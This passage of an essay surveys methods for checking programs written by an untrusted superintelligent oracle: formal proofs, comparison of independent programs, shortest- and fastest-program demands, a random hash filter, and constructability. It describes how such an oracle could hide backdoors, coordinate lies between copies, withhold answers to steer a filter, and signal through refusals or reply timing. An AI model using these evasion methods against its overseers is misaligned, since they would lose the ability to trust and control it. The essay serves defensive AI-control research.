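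The proof guarantees safety only if the real values stay within those ranges. If the heater sometimes adds 4 degrees a minute, the tank could reach 42, even though every step of the proof is valid. Cautious engineers could allow for anything from 0 to 10 degrees a minute, but the model would then permit temperatures of up to 72, and they could no longer prove that the tank stays below 40. A useful model has to include what really happens while still ruling out disaster.

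Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build such models for systems that matter. Ammann thinks this is possible in well-understood areas such as electrical grids, but agrees with Dickson that it won't work for chatbots. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, found it laughable to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful, and asked for a working demonstration.

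Ammann's most ambitious example is a check that a virus cannot infect people. Researchers would pair each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This would need far less computation than simulating a body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. But the check is sound only if the model of those proteins never misses a way in. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that proposals to verify biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The check also covers only human infection, so even a perfect version would not exclude a virus that destroys wheat.

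Ammann also wants to monitor systems while they run, and to switch to a safer backup if the measurements depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really believes they have a guarantee. This is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. But relying on the monitor means people must estimate how likely the whole system is to fail, since they can't prove the monitor will react in time.

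Dickson doubts that AI will help with the modelling until superintelligence arrives, and by then it would be too late. Barstad's overseers already have a superintelligence, so the timing matters less to them. But if they get the model from that superintelligence, which they distrust, they have to test the model against measurements before any proof about the world that relies on it is worth much.

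The other disagreement is about what people need to prove. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed calculating which DNA sequences are safe. A board of experts would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA-making machine cannot produce anything else. This property is easy to state and requires no model of the human body, so Dickson's argument about simulation doesn't apply.

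Dickson's objection about hardware still applies. A proof describes a machine, but people also have to know that the actual machine matches the description and that nobody has tampered with it. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. With these, people still have to trust a claim about the physical world, but a much smaller one than a claim about how a virus affects a body.

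The list is a drawback for anyone who wants new discoveries from an oracle. A new medicine would not be on the list, so the board would have to decide whether to add its sequence, and the proof about the machine would not help the board decide.

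## Hidden behaviour, and ways to leave less room for it

Because tests cover only the inputs people try and proofs cover only the requirements people state, an oracle could write a program that passes every check and still misbehaves on an untested input, in a way the specification doesn't forbid. Barstad's imaginary friend raises this objection, adding that the hidden behaviour may be subtle and need not be in any particular line of code. Barstad agrees that the concern is important, but leaves open whether overseers could ever rule out such behaviour or only make it unlikely.

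Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of machine-learning model can leave a backdoor that no feasible test will detect. People can also be misled by code they can read, as programmers have shown in public contests for innocent-looking code that secretly does something else. Random testing also helps little, because it easily misses behaviour that affects very few inputs.

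Barstad's countermeasures either restrict how the oracle may write the program or compare the program with something else.

### Code without special cases

Overseers could demand code that is as general as possible. A calculator, for example, should add all numbers by the same method. Barstad would be suspicious of one that had special circuitry for 237 + 418, or a separate way of multiplying numbers within a particular range. A program that misbehaves only on certain inputs has to treat them differently somewhere, and a rule against unexplained special cases makes that difference easier to notice. Overseers could also use one narrow program to look for ways to make another more general.

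But good programs have special cases too. A chess engine needs separate code for castling and for promoting pawns. Fast software often multiplies very large numbers by a different method from small ones, so Barstad's second example might be innocent. The overseers would have to judge the reason for each special case, and a superintelligence would be good at justifying them. They could avoid some of these judgements by accepting a slower program that uses one method throughout.

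Barstad also suggests rewriting different programs to share as many components as possible, even if this makes them slower or more complicated. If a chess engine and a program that plans delivery routes use the same search component, people can test it in both, and a good route may be much easier to recognise than a good move. A fault in the component would have to escape notice in every program that used it. But sharing doesn't help people check the parts specific to one task, such as the code that scores a chess position.

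### Comparing independent programs

People need to know the right answers to test a program, but not to compare it with another. Barstad proposes asking for several programs that do the same job on different principles, preferably from different AIs, and treating disagreement between them as suspicious. If the overseers run all the programs every time they need an answer, they don't have to guess beforehand which input might trigger misbehaviour. When one program misbehaves and the others don't, the outputs will differ, and the overseers can refuse to act on any of them.

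Barstad would compare the results of different requests as well as different programs. The overseers could give one copy of the oracle a lot of background information and another very little. They could also ask for an answer directly, for a program that produces it, and for a program that writes such programs, then check whether the answers agree.

Comparison works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Two good chess engines often prefer different moves, so overseers who treated every difference as a warning would get many false alarms. If two programs are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they must give the same answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

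A more serious problem is that the AIs writing the programs may share a motive. Two copies of the same oracle can coordinate a lie without communicating. Each can work out which inputs matter most and which wrong answer the other would choose, just as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. The false disproof that got past two independently written proof checkers had to exploit a different bug in each, but two programs written by AIs with the same aim may deliberately contain the same fault. It should help to use AIs that different teams trained in different ways, or to have people write one of the programs. Neither helps much if every sufficiently capable AI would gain from the same deception.

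A proof that two programs always give the same output is stronger than a comparison, because it covers every input. Programmers already rely on simple cases of this reasoning, as when they replace *a* + *b* with *b* + *a*. Barstad points out that such proofs are easy to refute if they are wrong, because a single input on which the two programs differ is enough. That input would also cast doubt on the proof system and whoever built it. The proof is most useful when people already trust one of the programs, as in de Moura's example of a short function and its more efficient version. If the oracle wrote both, the proof shows only that any faults in one program's output also appear in the other's.

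### Parts from separate tools

The overseers could also have the oracle supply only a high-level design, as in one version of Barstad's scheme, and use separate narrow programs to write the parts from their descriptions. A request for a sorting routine doesn't reveal whether the routine will end up in a chess engine or a medical database, so the narrow program that writes it has little basis for choosing when to misbehave. People can also test that narrow program on many other jobs before they rely on it.

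To check that nothing unintended has been added, Barstad suggests a loop in which one tool turns a description into code, a second turns the code back into a description, a third writes new code from that description, and so on. If the program gradually changes, either a tool is unreliable or the description leaves something out. However, a fault will remain through every round if the tools describe and reproduce it accurately.

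If the oracle wrote all the tools, it could have planned how they would work together, and the overseers would face the same problem with the tools as they did with the program. They may still be better off, because a tool that writes small routines has a narrower job that is easier to specify and test. But even parts with no hidden behaviour can fail in combination. If one part reports a temperature in Celsius and another expects Fahrenheit, each may meet its own description while the whole program gives wrong results. The oracle still controls the design that joins the parts, so people would need to examine that design especially closely.

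### Searching for code that rarely matters

Barstad also proposes using another narrow program to search for changes to the code that alter the output on only a small share of inputs. This program could also look for simplifications that change many outputs without lowering their average quality. If people can remove code without making the program worse, they might as well, because keeping it gives them more to inspect and possibly more to fear.

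In a variant of the search, the search program tries to rewrite the code, without making it longer, so that it performs just as well inside the test range but differently outside it. This should be hard for a function that squares a number, because almost any change would also make the answers that people can check worse. If such a rewrite is easy to find, passing the tests is weak evidence of how the program behaves outside the range. Barstad would then trust both the program and the system that wrote it less.

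A search for code that rarely affects the output would also flag many programs with no hidden behaviour. In the modern calendar, years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The code for this rule changes the calendar in only three years out of every 400, but a date program without it is wrong. A person would have to recognise why the flagged code was there, which is easy for a calendar but could be very hard for a program that designs proteins.

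The search may also miss something, because no general method can decide whether a given piece of code will ever affect the output. Finding nothing may just mean that the search was too weak. Barstad claims only that efficient ways of identifying such code, if people can find them, might make deliberate hiding harder. Overseers could insist on programs built from simple, separate components, which are much easier to search than programs in which everything affects everything else.

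### The shortest program

Each of these searches looks for something extra in the program. Overseers might instead leave no room for extras by demanding the shortest program that passes their checks, as in Barstad's contest to calculate the area of a square.

The strictest form of this idea leaves the AI no choice about which answer to give. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) describes how to get a mathematical proof from an untrusted AI, or "genie", through a filter that reveals only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof. People first ask for a proof of length 1, then ask a new genie for one of length 2, and so on until one succeeds, perhaps at length 10,000,000. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1. They repeat this for each remaining digit. After about 20 million questions, they have the shortest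 proof the genies could find, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several of that length.

No genie chose that proof, so it should carry no message. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that a genie cannot make the filter answer "yes" without providing a real proof. But it can pretend to have found nothing, and doing so at the right moments could steer the process towards a proof it prefers. Christiano's scheme therefore depends on giving every genie a reason to succeed.

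The same procedure could pick out the shortest program that passes a set of checks, but people may not want that program. One reader of *Asking Precise Questions* objected that the shortest program that settles a mathematical question within a time limit may just print a stored proof. The time limit allows this, but dropping it would make the request unworkable because, as another reader noted, nobody can always tell whether a shorter program would eventually stop.

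Very short code is also hard to read. The first reader expected it to be so obscure that nobody would know which bits to change to adapt it to a new task. Overseers who demand the shortest program give up much of the transparency Barstad wants, because helpful names and separate components take up space. They could leave names and comments out of the length count, but compact logic can be baffling even when its variables are well named.

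Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably a powerful general optimiser, meaning a program that searches for whatever best achieves some goal. Such a program can be short because it works out the details when it runs. Most of the simple goals it might have are not human goals, but it could still perform well while people were selecting it, so that it could pursue its own goal later. Hubinger says the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning. If it is even partly right, though, choosing short programs gives no protection against hidden behaviour on the difficult tasks for which people would most want a superintelligence's help.

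### The fastest program

A deceptive program of this kind must both do the task and work out whether people are still testing it, which takes extra computation. Overseers might therefore get an honest program by asking for the one that does the task with the least computation.

Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question* (2018), using circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations without loops. The smallest circuit for a task is the one with the fewest operations. Suppose a circuit predicts someone's behaviour well, but only because part of it, which Christiano calls a "daemon", has its own goals and has concluded that good predictions will serve them. Some of the circuit's operations are used to decide whether to predict well. Replacing those operations with a fixed "yes" would produce a smaller circuit that predicted equally well and could never decide otherwise. So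 the smallest circuit should not contain a daemon.

Christiano offered this as an intuition and explained that it is hard to prove because the terms are vague and the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation that nobody can separate them. In an extreme case, cryptography could disguise the circuit so well that no efficient method would find the smaller one. An oracle could then give overseers a larger circuit and say it was the smallest it knew, and they would have no practical way to show that it was lying.

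Hubinger replies that the smallest circuit may itself contain a learning process. For example, a circuit might have to handle a large set of tasks, each of which supplies some labelled pictures and asks for the label of a new one. The smallest circuit that handles all of them might learn a separate model for each task and then run it. Its learning process is as fast as possible, but the models it finds need not be the fastest ones, so the argument against daemons does not apply to them. The learning process searches for a model that solves each task, but it may happen to find a deceptive one. If it does so on even one task, the smallest circuit for the whole set behaves deceptively on that task.

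Readers disputed the argument's first condition, that learning would be the fastest method. One reader of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, and that a direct solution would be faster if anyone could find it. For a small set of inputs, a table of stored answers might be faster still. Hubinger answered that a table grows with every task, so a learning method must eventually do better. For example, no table could match a good general method for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The reader accepted this about tables but still expected direct rules of thumb to beat learning.

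Another reader noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it would work just as well for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive, then so is the smallest circuit for a single, combined task. Whether any such set exists is still an open question.

The dispute somewhat supports Barstad's preference for narrow programs. Hubinger's counterexample depends on tasks varying widely enough to make learning something new each time worthwhile. A program that only plans delivery routes gives the oracle less reason to include a general learning process, and overseers could forbid one. For more ambitious systems, demanding speed may reduce performance too much. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later and somewhat speculative views, says that deceptive models use more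 computation than honest ones, but that penalising computation is unlikely to work because the resulting models would not perform competitively.

### A random filter

Demanding the shortest or fastest program limits the oracle's choice, but that program may be a bad one. Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes limiting the choice at random instead. Some outputs that pass the overseers' checks are dangerous because they also serve a hidden aim of the oracle's. Fischer argues that these must be rare, since an output that happens to do two difficult things is much rarer than one that does only the first. So before making the request, the overseers randomly rule out nearly all possible outputs, and the oracle has to find one that passes the checks among those that remain.

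Suppose there are 10<sup>30</sup> acceptable outputs, of which 10<sup>10</sup> are dangerous, and the filter keeps one output in 10<sup>20</sup>. Each dangerous output has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of surviving, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one in ten billion. The filter still leaves about 10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> acceptable outputs for the oracle to find.

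The overseers rule out most outputs with a randomly chosen formula, called a hash function, because nobody could go through a list of 10<sup>30</sup>. The function turns any output into a number. In a small example, they might label the possible outputs 0 to 100 and pick two random numbers, say 37 and 12. They multiply an output's label by 37, add 12, and take the remainder after dividing by 101. The output passes if the remainder is below 10, so about one in ten passes. Output 5 gives 197, which leaves a remainder of 96, so it fails. Output 8 gives 308, which leaves 5, so it passes.

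With a formula of this type, the chance that one output passes doesn't depend on whether any other single output does. Fischer shows that this is enough to make the number that pass predictable. In the example with 10<sup>30</sup> acceptable outputs, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the number that pass is within 0.01 per cent of 10<sup>10</sup>, and at most a 10<sup>−10</sup> chance that none do.

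The overseers can tell the oracle exactly which formula they are using, unlike with most tests, which a dishonest oracle can defeat if it knows what they contain. If no dangerous output passes the filter, the oracle can't find one that does, however intelligent it is. The overseers only have to keep the oracle from influencing the random numbers and check that its output passes the filter and meets their other requirements.

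The filter makes the oracle's job harder. An oracle that could find acceptable outputs only by trial and error would have to try about 10<sup>20</sup> outputs before one passed. Fischer took the idea from blockchains, which deliberately make computers do this kind of search. He suggests a milder filter might be enough for an oracle of limited ability, which could fail to find a dangerous output even if a few would pass.

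Fischer thinks the method works especially well against hidden behaviour in software. A commenter asked how anyone could be sure that AI-written tools contained no backdoor that relied on several obscure flaws in the compiler and the hardware at once. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among all the valid ways of writing the program, as the filter requires.

Applying the filter to code takes care, because people can write the same program in many ways. Suppose the oracle can make 40 two-way choices that don't affect what the program does, such as which of two names to give a variable. Every program then has about 10<sup>12</sup> versions, so there are 10<sup>22</sup> dangerous outputs instead of 10<sup>10</sup>, and a filter that keeps one in 10<sup>20</sup> will let about a hundred through. The overseers could make the filter stricter to match, since the number of acceptable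 outputs has grown by the same factor. Or they could convert all code to a standard form before filtering, so that these versions count as one.

### When unsafe designs are common

Even a perfect filter is no safer than picking an acceptable output at random. If one in a hundred acceptable outputs is dangerous, a filter strict enough to leave only one output will still leave a dangerous one about 1 per cent of the time. The method's safety therefore depends on dangerous outputs being rare. The writer Gwern, commenting on *How to safely use an optimizer*, argued that they are not, because there are far more ways for a computer system to be insecure than secure, and security takes hard work that an indifferent oracle has no reason to do.

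In Gwern's example, people ask an oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer. They inspect every plan and correctly conclude that the oracle isn't plotting anything. The plan involves storing data on rented computers, and nobody changes the default password on the databases. Within hours strangers have copied the oracle, and soon thousands of people are running it without safeguards. The oracle knew that people often make this mistake, but the plan didn't mention it because it had nothing to do with curing cancer.

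Fischer accepted the distinction between harm that an oracle plans and harm that it fails to prevent, but thought that eliminating planned harm would be extremely useful. The overseers would then be defending against accidents and human attackers instead of a superintelligence. They could prevent the leak in Gwern's story by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway, and that commercial and political pressures would make them just as careless again. Fischer agreed that the filter would not prevent this carelessness.

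Gwern also argued that where unsafe choices are common, an oracle needs very little freedom to do harm. For example, it could pick the less secure of two respectable databases. Another commenter objected that this example gives the oracle control over one important decision, whereas a filter that leaves two plans only lets it choose between two random ones. Fischer agreed with the objection, but it doesn't fully answer Gwern. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use the less secure database. If two random plans survive the filter, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them uses it, and with ten survivors the chance is 99.9 per cent. With 10<sup>10</sup> survivors, as in the earlier example, an oracle selecting for the weakness would be practically certain to find a plan that has it. A random filter won't rule out common weaknesses, so overseers have to exclude them in the specification.

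The filter also works poorly for the most ambitious requests. One commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare among plans that could change the course of history, since most of these involve technology powerful enough to take over the world. Fischer had already restricted the method to goals that most acceptable outputs achieve without anything like the oracle's release. That excludes asking an AI that runs a paperclip factory for 10<sup>30</sup> paperclips, which would go badly with any filter. Another commenter compared handing people advanced designs to giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without mentioning radioactivity. Such a design could involve no deception and still kill its users, so people would have to understand it before building it.

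### An oracle that withholds answers

To set the filter, the overseers need a rough idea of how many outputs are acceptable and how many are dangerous. Fischer suggests estimating the first number from similar, easier problems with known solutions, but admits it isn't clear how to choose the setting in practice. If the overseers overestimate the number of acceptable outputs, the filter may be so strict that nothing passes, and an honest oracle will have to report that it found no answer.

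The natural response is to relax the filter and ask again, which a dishonest oracle can exploit. In the earlier example, it could find one of the 10<sup>10</sup> acceptable outputs that pass but claim that there are none. Suppose the overseers make the filter ten times weaker after each reported failure. By the time the filter keeps one output in 10<sup>11</sup>, there may be a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous output passes. Two steps later, about ten dangerous outputs pass, and the oracle can return one of them as its first success. To the overseers, this looks just like an honest oracle working on a problem with fewer solutions than expected.

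One commenter proposed starting with an extremely strict filter and relaxing it slowly, so that the oracle would have hardly any freedom in choosing the first answer to appear. Fischer warned that this is dangerous if the oracle is withholding answers. The commenter replied that people should give up on such an oracle, but they would first have to know that it was withholding answers.

The overseers can protect themselves by deciding in advance how far they will relax the filter. If they begin at one in 10<sup>20</sup> and refuse to relax it past one in 10<sup>18</sup>, three attempts have a combined chance of at most about one in 90 million of admitting a dangerous output. They will sometimes have to go without an answer, and the calculation is only as accurate as their guess at the number of dangerous outputs.

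Fischer's main defence is to put the same question to different oracles. If one finds an answer that another said did not exist, the overseers can scrap or retrain the second. This fails if every sufficiently capable oracle withholds the same answers. Fischer describes how that could happen without communication, if there were a natural dividing line between problems and each oracle reasoned that others like it would refuse to answer those on one side. But the oracles would also have to predict correctly which answers people could get another way, and a single wrong prediction could expose them.

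An oracle can also communicate by refusing to answer. A commenter pointed out that it sends one bit each time it decides whether to reply, and wondered whether a kilobyte of such messages might be enough to take over the world. Sending a kilobyte this way would take about 8,000 questions. The oracle could also send information through the timing of its replies, though the overseers can prevent this by releasing every result after a fixed delay. Fischer thought the total could be considerably worse than a kilobyte if the oracle's silences led people to ask more questions, or different ones. The commenter suggested scrapping every oracle that failed to answer and training a new one, but worried that the new oracles might cooperate with their predecessors in a single long-term plan.

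## How much a narrow, readable program can do

Overseers gain little from a program that is safe to run but can't do what they need. A program that sorts names is easy to check, but people can already write one. Overseers would want a superintelligence for things like new medicines, and a program that could design them might need much of the knowledge and flexibility that make the superintelligence itself hard to trust. This is a problem for Barstad's method, because the more a program can do, the more it may resemble the AI that wrote it, and the harder it becomes to check.

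### Reasons for pessimism

Hand-written AI has a discouraging record. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". Some worked well in narrow fields, but they handled unforeseen cases badly, and the rules became expensive to maintain as they multiplied. Programmers never managed to write rules that recognise everyday objects in photographs as reliably as neural networks do. People can recognise a flower at a glance but can't say exactly how they do it, so they can't write the rules down for a program.

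Some writers on AI risk also argue that a program for open-ended work must contain a general reasoner. Suppose an oracle has to plan a series of twelve biological experiments in advance, each with ten possible results. A complete plan would have to cover a trillion possible sequences of results. The oracle could instead supply a program that interprets each result as it arrives and chooses the next step. But a surprising result in biology may force people to rethink their theories, and a program that could do that would be reasoning much as a scientist does. The overseers would then have to determine whether they could trust this reasoner, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. A clearly organised mind is probably also harder to design than a messy one, so even a willing oracle might be unable to supply a readable one.

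This is a good argument about research plans, but it doesn't apply to every program that has to handle something new. A chess engine handles positions nobody foresaw by searching and scoring them in a fixed way, without ever revising its model of the game. A program needs general reasoning only when new observations can change how the problem should be defined. That happens often in science but rarely in planning delivery routes. Even in science, a simple program might find some cures by directing an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

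### Better code, or more programs

Hand-written rules have failed, but Barstad argues that a superintelligence could write far better ones. Barstad suggests that defining vague concepts such as "person" or "happy" in code may be infeasible only for humans, though people often say that nobody can do it. A superintelligence could write the rules itself, or write a narrow program that extracts them from books and archives. The overseers could then test the rules against the judgements of real people.

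This is plausible, since expert systems suffered partly because they took specialists and programmers so long to write and maintain. But it makes the program much bigger. Each of ten million rules could be clear without anyone understanding how they work together.

There is some evidence that people can extract readable ideas from an unreadable system. Researchers identified chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a neural-network program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. So at least some of the network's knowledge can be used without the network. Nobody has built an equally strong program from such concepts, and it is unclear whether enough of them would add up to one.

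In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single general agent. They could instead have a large and growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, and some of which help develop new services. Together, the services could do almost anything, although no single service could.

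This eases the dilemma, because overseers can check each service against its own job. But someone still has to decide which services to use, in what order, and what to do when none of them fits. If people make these decisions, the system can work only as fast as they do. If a program makes them for open-ended work, it may need the general reasoning that the overseers wanted to keep out. Drexler's services also don't have to be readable, and many could be neural networks, so overseers who wanted Barstad's kind of transparency would have to add that requirement.

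### Constructability

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed constructability, a method of building AI that uses both ideas. Instead of training one large neural network, developers would start with an ordinary program and have language models extend it. Each new feature or correction would be submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers examine before it is added to the code. The first systems would be hybrids that used small networks for tasks such as detecting a shape, and developers would gradually replace these networks with plain code.

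Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is the chess engine Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human before it adopted a neural network in 2020. They point out that it had gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. A 700-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 98 per cent against the older version, so readable code can improve greatly without getting longer. But Stockfish's developers could test every change by playing thousands of games, and most tasks have no such convenient test. The developers also eventually added the neural network because it made the engine stronger.

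Segerie and Gédéon thought people might simply never have put enough work into explicit code. By their estimates, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took about 100 person-years to build, while Google's entire codebase took about 1.8 million. They also calculated that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these would fill 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS. An AI might well be able to write that much, but a reviewer reading 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read it.

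They also built a small prototype that recognised one kind of flower in photographs. It relied on an outline of how visible features combine. For example, a flower head is a central disc surrounded by petals. Small networks learned to detect petals and discs, and combining them gave a flower-head detector that was right 85 per cent of the time. The full system scored 76 per cent on pictures where guessing would have scored 50. An ordinary network trained directly on the whole task scored 92 per cent. Segerie and Gédéon give the size limit on their networks as 1,000 neurons in one place and 1,000 parameters in another. Each neuron usually has many parameters, so these limits are very different, and it's unclear how fair the comparison was.

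Gédéon explained in *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, a Manifund appeal for money to continue the work, that one of the prototype's small networks had at first learned the wrong task and that the network above it could adapt to the mistake. This problem was more worrying than the prototype's accuracy, because the system could be accurate overall even if its parts didn't do what their labels implied. For example, a "petal detector" might respond to white backgrounds, and the system could still work while its diagram misled readers.

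The follow-up project would have extended the prototype to five kinds of object and tried to build a language model out of understandable parts. By April 2025 the appeal had closed without funding. One sympathetic commenter on the Manifund page thought writing whole systems in plain code would very likely be a dead end for the kinds of AI people worry about most. The commenter was more hopeful about replacing one large model with several smaller ones, even if each remained a neural network.

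Unlike Barstad, Segerie and Gédéon assumed, as a working hypothesis, that they could neglect deep deception by the AI that writes the code. If they were wrong, reviewers would again face all the problems of hidden behaviour, with far more code to read. Segerie and Gédéon also considered a fully autonomous general AI too dangerous even if people could read its code.

### Writing the rules of a game

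Other researchers have since had AI models write programs instead of giving answers, mostly to get better or faster results. Their experiments measure how well the programs perform and, less often, how readable they are. They don't test whether this approach protects users from a dishonest model, because the researchers didn't set up any of the models to deceive users.

One of the clearest comparisons comes from Murphy's game programs, which combine AI-written code for a game's rules with a standard search algorithm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code from the game's written rules and records of five games. Software turned the records into tests of the code's predictions and sent any errors back to Gemini until the code passed every test or Gemini ran out of attempts. The finished program then played against Gemini, which chose its own moves using the same written rules and records.

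The program did at least as well as Gemini in nine of ten games, including some invented for the study so that they could not have been in Gemini's training data. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search algorithm using the game's true code, so relying on AI-written rules did little to weaken its play. Part of its advantage over Gemini came from making legal moves, since a player that failed to supply one in time forfeited the game. Murphy interprets the result in the card game gin rummy as a sign of how weakly Gemini played.

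Gin rummy was also the game the code handled worst. Scoring a hand takes several stages, in which players lay down sets of cards, add to each other's sets and count what is left, and this was too intricate for the method in 2025. After 500 requests to the model, the code still got at least a fifth of the test predictions wrong.

A program can also pass all its tests and still play badly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes a small board game whose rules include a tiebreak based on the pieces left on the board. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 per cent of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent ones. A program without the tiebreak passed every test based on random games and was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions its search visited. It scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when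 both sides had the true rules.

Random tests can miss a rare rule just as they miss a rare fault, and the paper estimates the expected harm by multiplying the chance of missing the rule by the harm its absence does in play. A set of 40 random games would miss the tiebreak 36 per cent of the time, and a set of 200 would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But giving the models more examples didn't help them fix the code. They translated the rules they were given and never inferred the missing one, even from examples chosen to reveal it.

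Better-chosen tests did help. For a second game, the researcher built a program that drew the wrong conclusions about hidden information. It passed all 8,156 checks based on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a trusted, competent player exposed the fault. Overseers could do the same where such a player exists, but often the oracle would be the only competent one. In the board game, the fault came from an incomplete description of the rules, but a dishonest oracle with a complete description could choose which rule to leave out.

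Even so, having the AI write only the rules is close to what Barstad had in mind. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the common step as moving predictions out of the language model and into something people can inspect, replay and verify independently. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write such programs. If that works well enough, overseers might not need the superintelligence for this job and could use a weaker model that they have more reason to trust.

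### Programs that choose actions themselves

Planning takes time, so some researchers have the AI write a program that reacts directly to what happens, without planning. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs to play six Atari video games and revise them after each attempt. One program for Pong moved its bat towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. Given a record of the game, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later and to position the bat more precisely. The score rose from −8 to +18. A language model that chose each move itself scored −17 and took over a second per move, while the program took about 11 millionths of a second.

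The programs beat direct play by a language model in all six games. They did better than neural networks trained on 20 million steps of play in three games and worse in the other three. But separate software turned each screen image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, so the experiment didn't test the programs on recognizing objects in images, the kind of task at which hand-written code has done worst.

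Ahmed and colleagues also had the model write programs to play the game Flappy Bird, then altered the game's physics in eight ways. The programs still worked without adjustment after some changes, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap to fly through. For several others, adjusting the numbers in the code was enough. When gravity pulled upwards, no choice of numbers worked, because the game now required a program with a different structure.

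AI-written programs have now managed much harder tasks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments. Codex wrote programs to act in these environments, then tested and improved the programs. In 15 of 16 tasks, the programs beat neural networks trained by a standard method, usually after far less practice.

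Some of the rules behind these results are easy to read in the code, and a reader can see why they work. In a battle from the video game StarCraft, one kind of unit retreats when a certain enemy comes within 2.8 map units, and attacks again when it is safe. Another kind ranks enemies by distance and remaining strength. Since these units all use the same ranking, they tend to attack the same enemy without communicating.

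The programs were weaker when Codex had to work from recorded data on tasks that need precise, continuous movement. On simulated walking and running robots they averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best learning method. On a simulated robot hand they averaged 17.4 against 34.8. One program for a running robot used a statistical model, which Codex had fitted to ten recorded runs, to predict what the robot should do next. It contained no readable rules about running. Writing such a program in Python doesn't make it transparent, because most of its behaviour comes from fitted numbers.

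These programs could also fail almost completely after a small change. In four maze-like tasks, they succeeded every time when they could see a seven-by-seven square of cells. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the view to five by five, the success rate fell to 1 per cent or less on every task. Codex then revised each program once, without testing it, and the rate returned to nearly 100 per cent. Revision did not always work. After one revision, a StarCraft program written for battles of eight units against nine won 94 per cent of battles of ten against eleven, but none of 27 against 30.

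Here the general reasoner rewrites the program from outside, rather than being part of it as the pessimists expected. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) takes this further with a coding agent that explores an unfamiliar puzzle and keeps its current theory of how the puzzle works as a Python program. After new observations, the agent repeatedly simplifies the program, replacing special cases with more general rules while checking that the program still passes its tests.

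This arrangement keeps each program narrow, but it would be awkward with an untrusted oracle. Every rewrite is a new request, so the oracle learns what situation has arisen and can tailor its reply. The overseers also have to check the program again. They could manage this if surprises forced a rewrite a few times a year, but not every hour unless checking had become very fast.

### Searching for mathematical constructions

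AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to make altered copies of the best programs so far. A scoring program rates the copies, and the best of them become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

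The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways, which require very different kinds of checking. In "search mode", each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best example it can. These programs are hard to interpret, but people only need to check the example. One task was to mark as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Others had previously managed 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had failed to reach 112 after months of attempts. AlphaEvolve did so within a few days. A simple program can confirm the result by examining all 227,920 sets of three marked points, so the overseers of an untrusted oracle could safely ask it for such an answer directly.

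In "generalizer mode", the program has to solve a problem at every size, so people can't check all its answers and have to understand its method instead. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for one problem in three dimensions. A second AI system proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third turned that argument into a formal proof. AlphaEvolve also found a construction in four dimensions, but the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

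Georgiev and colleagues found that giving AlphaEvolve less information could encourage readable, general programs. When they gave it earlier solutions only for small cases, it was more likely to find a basic idea that also worked for large ones. Barstad also suggests giving some copies of an oracle very little information, though for safety rather than better mathematics.

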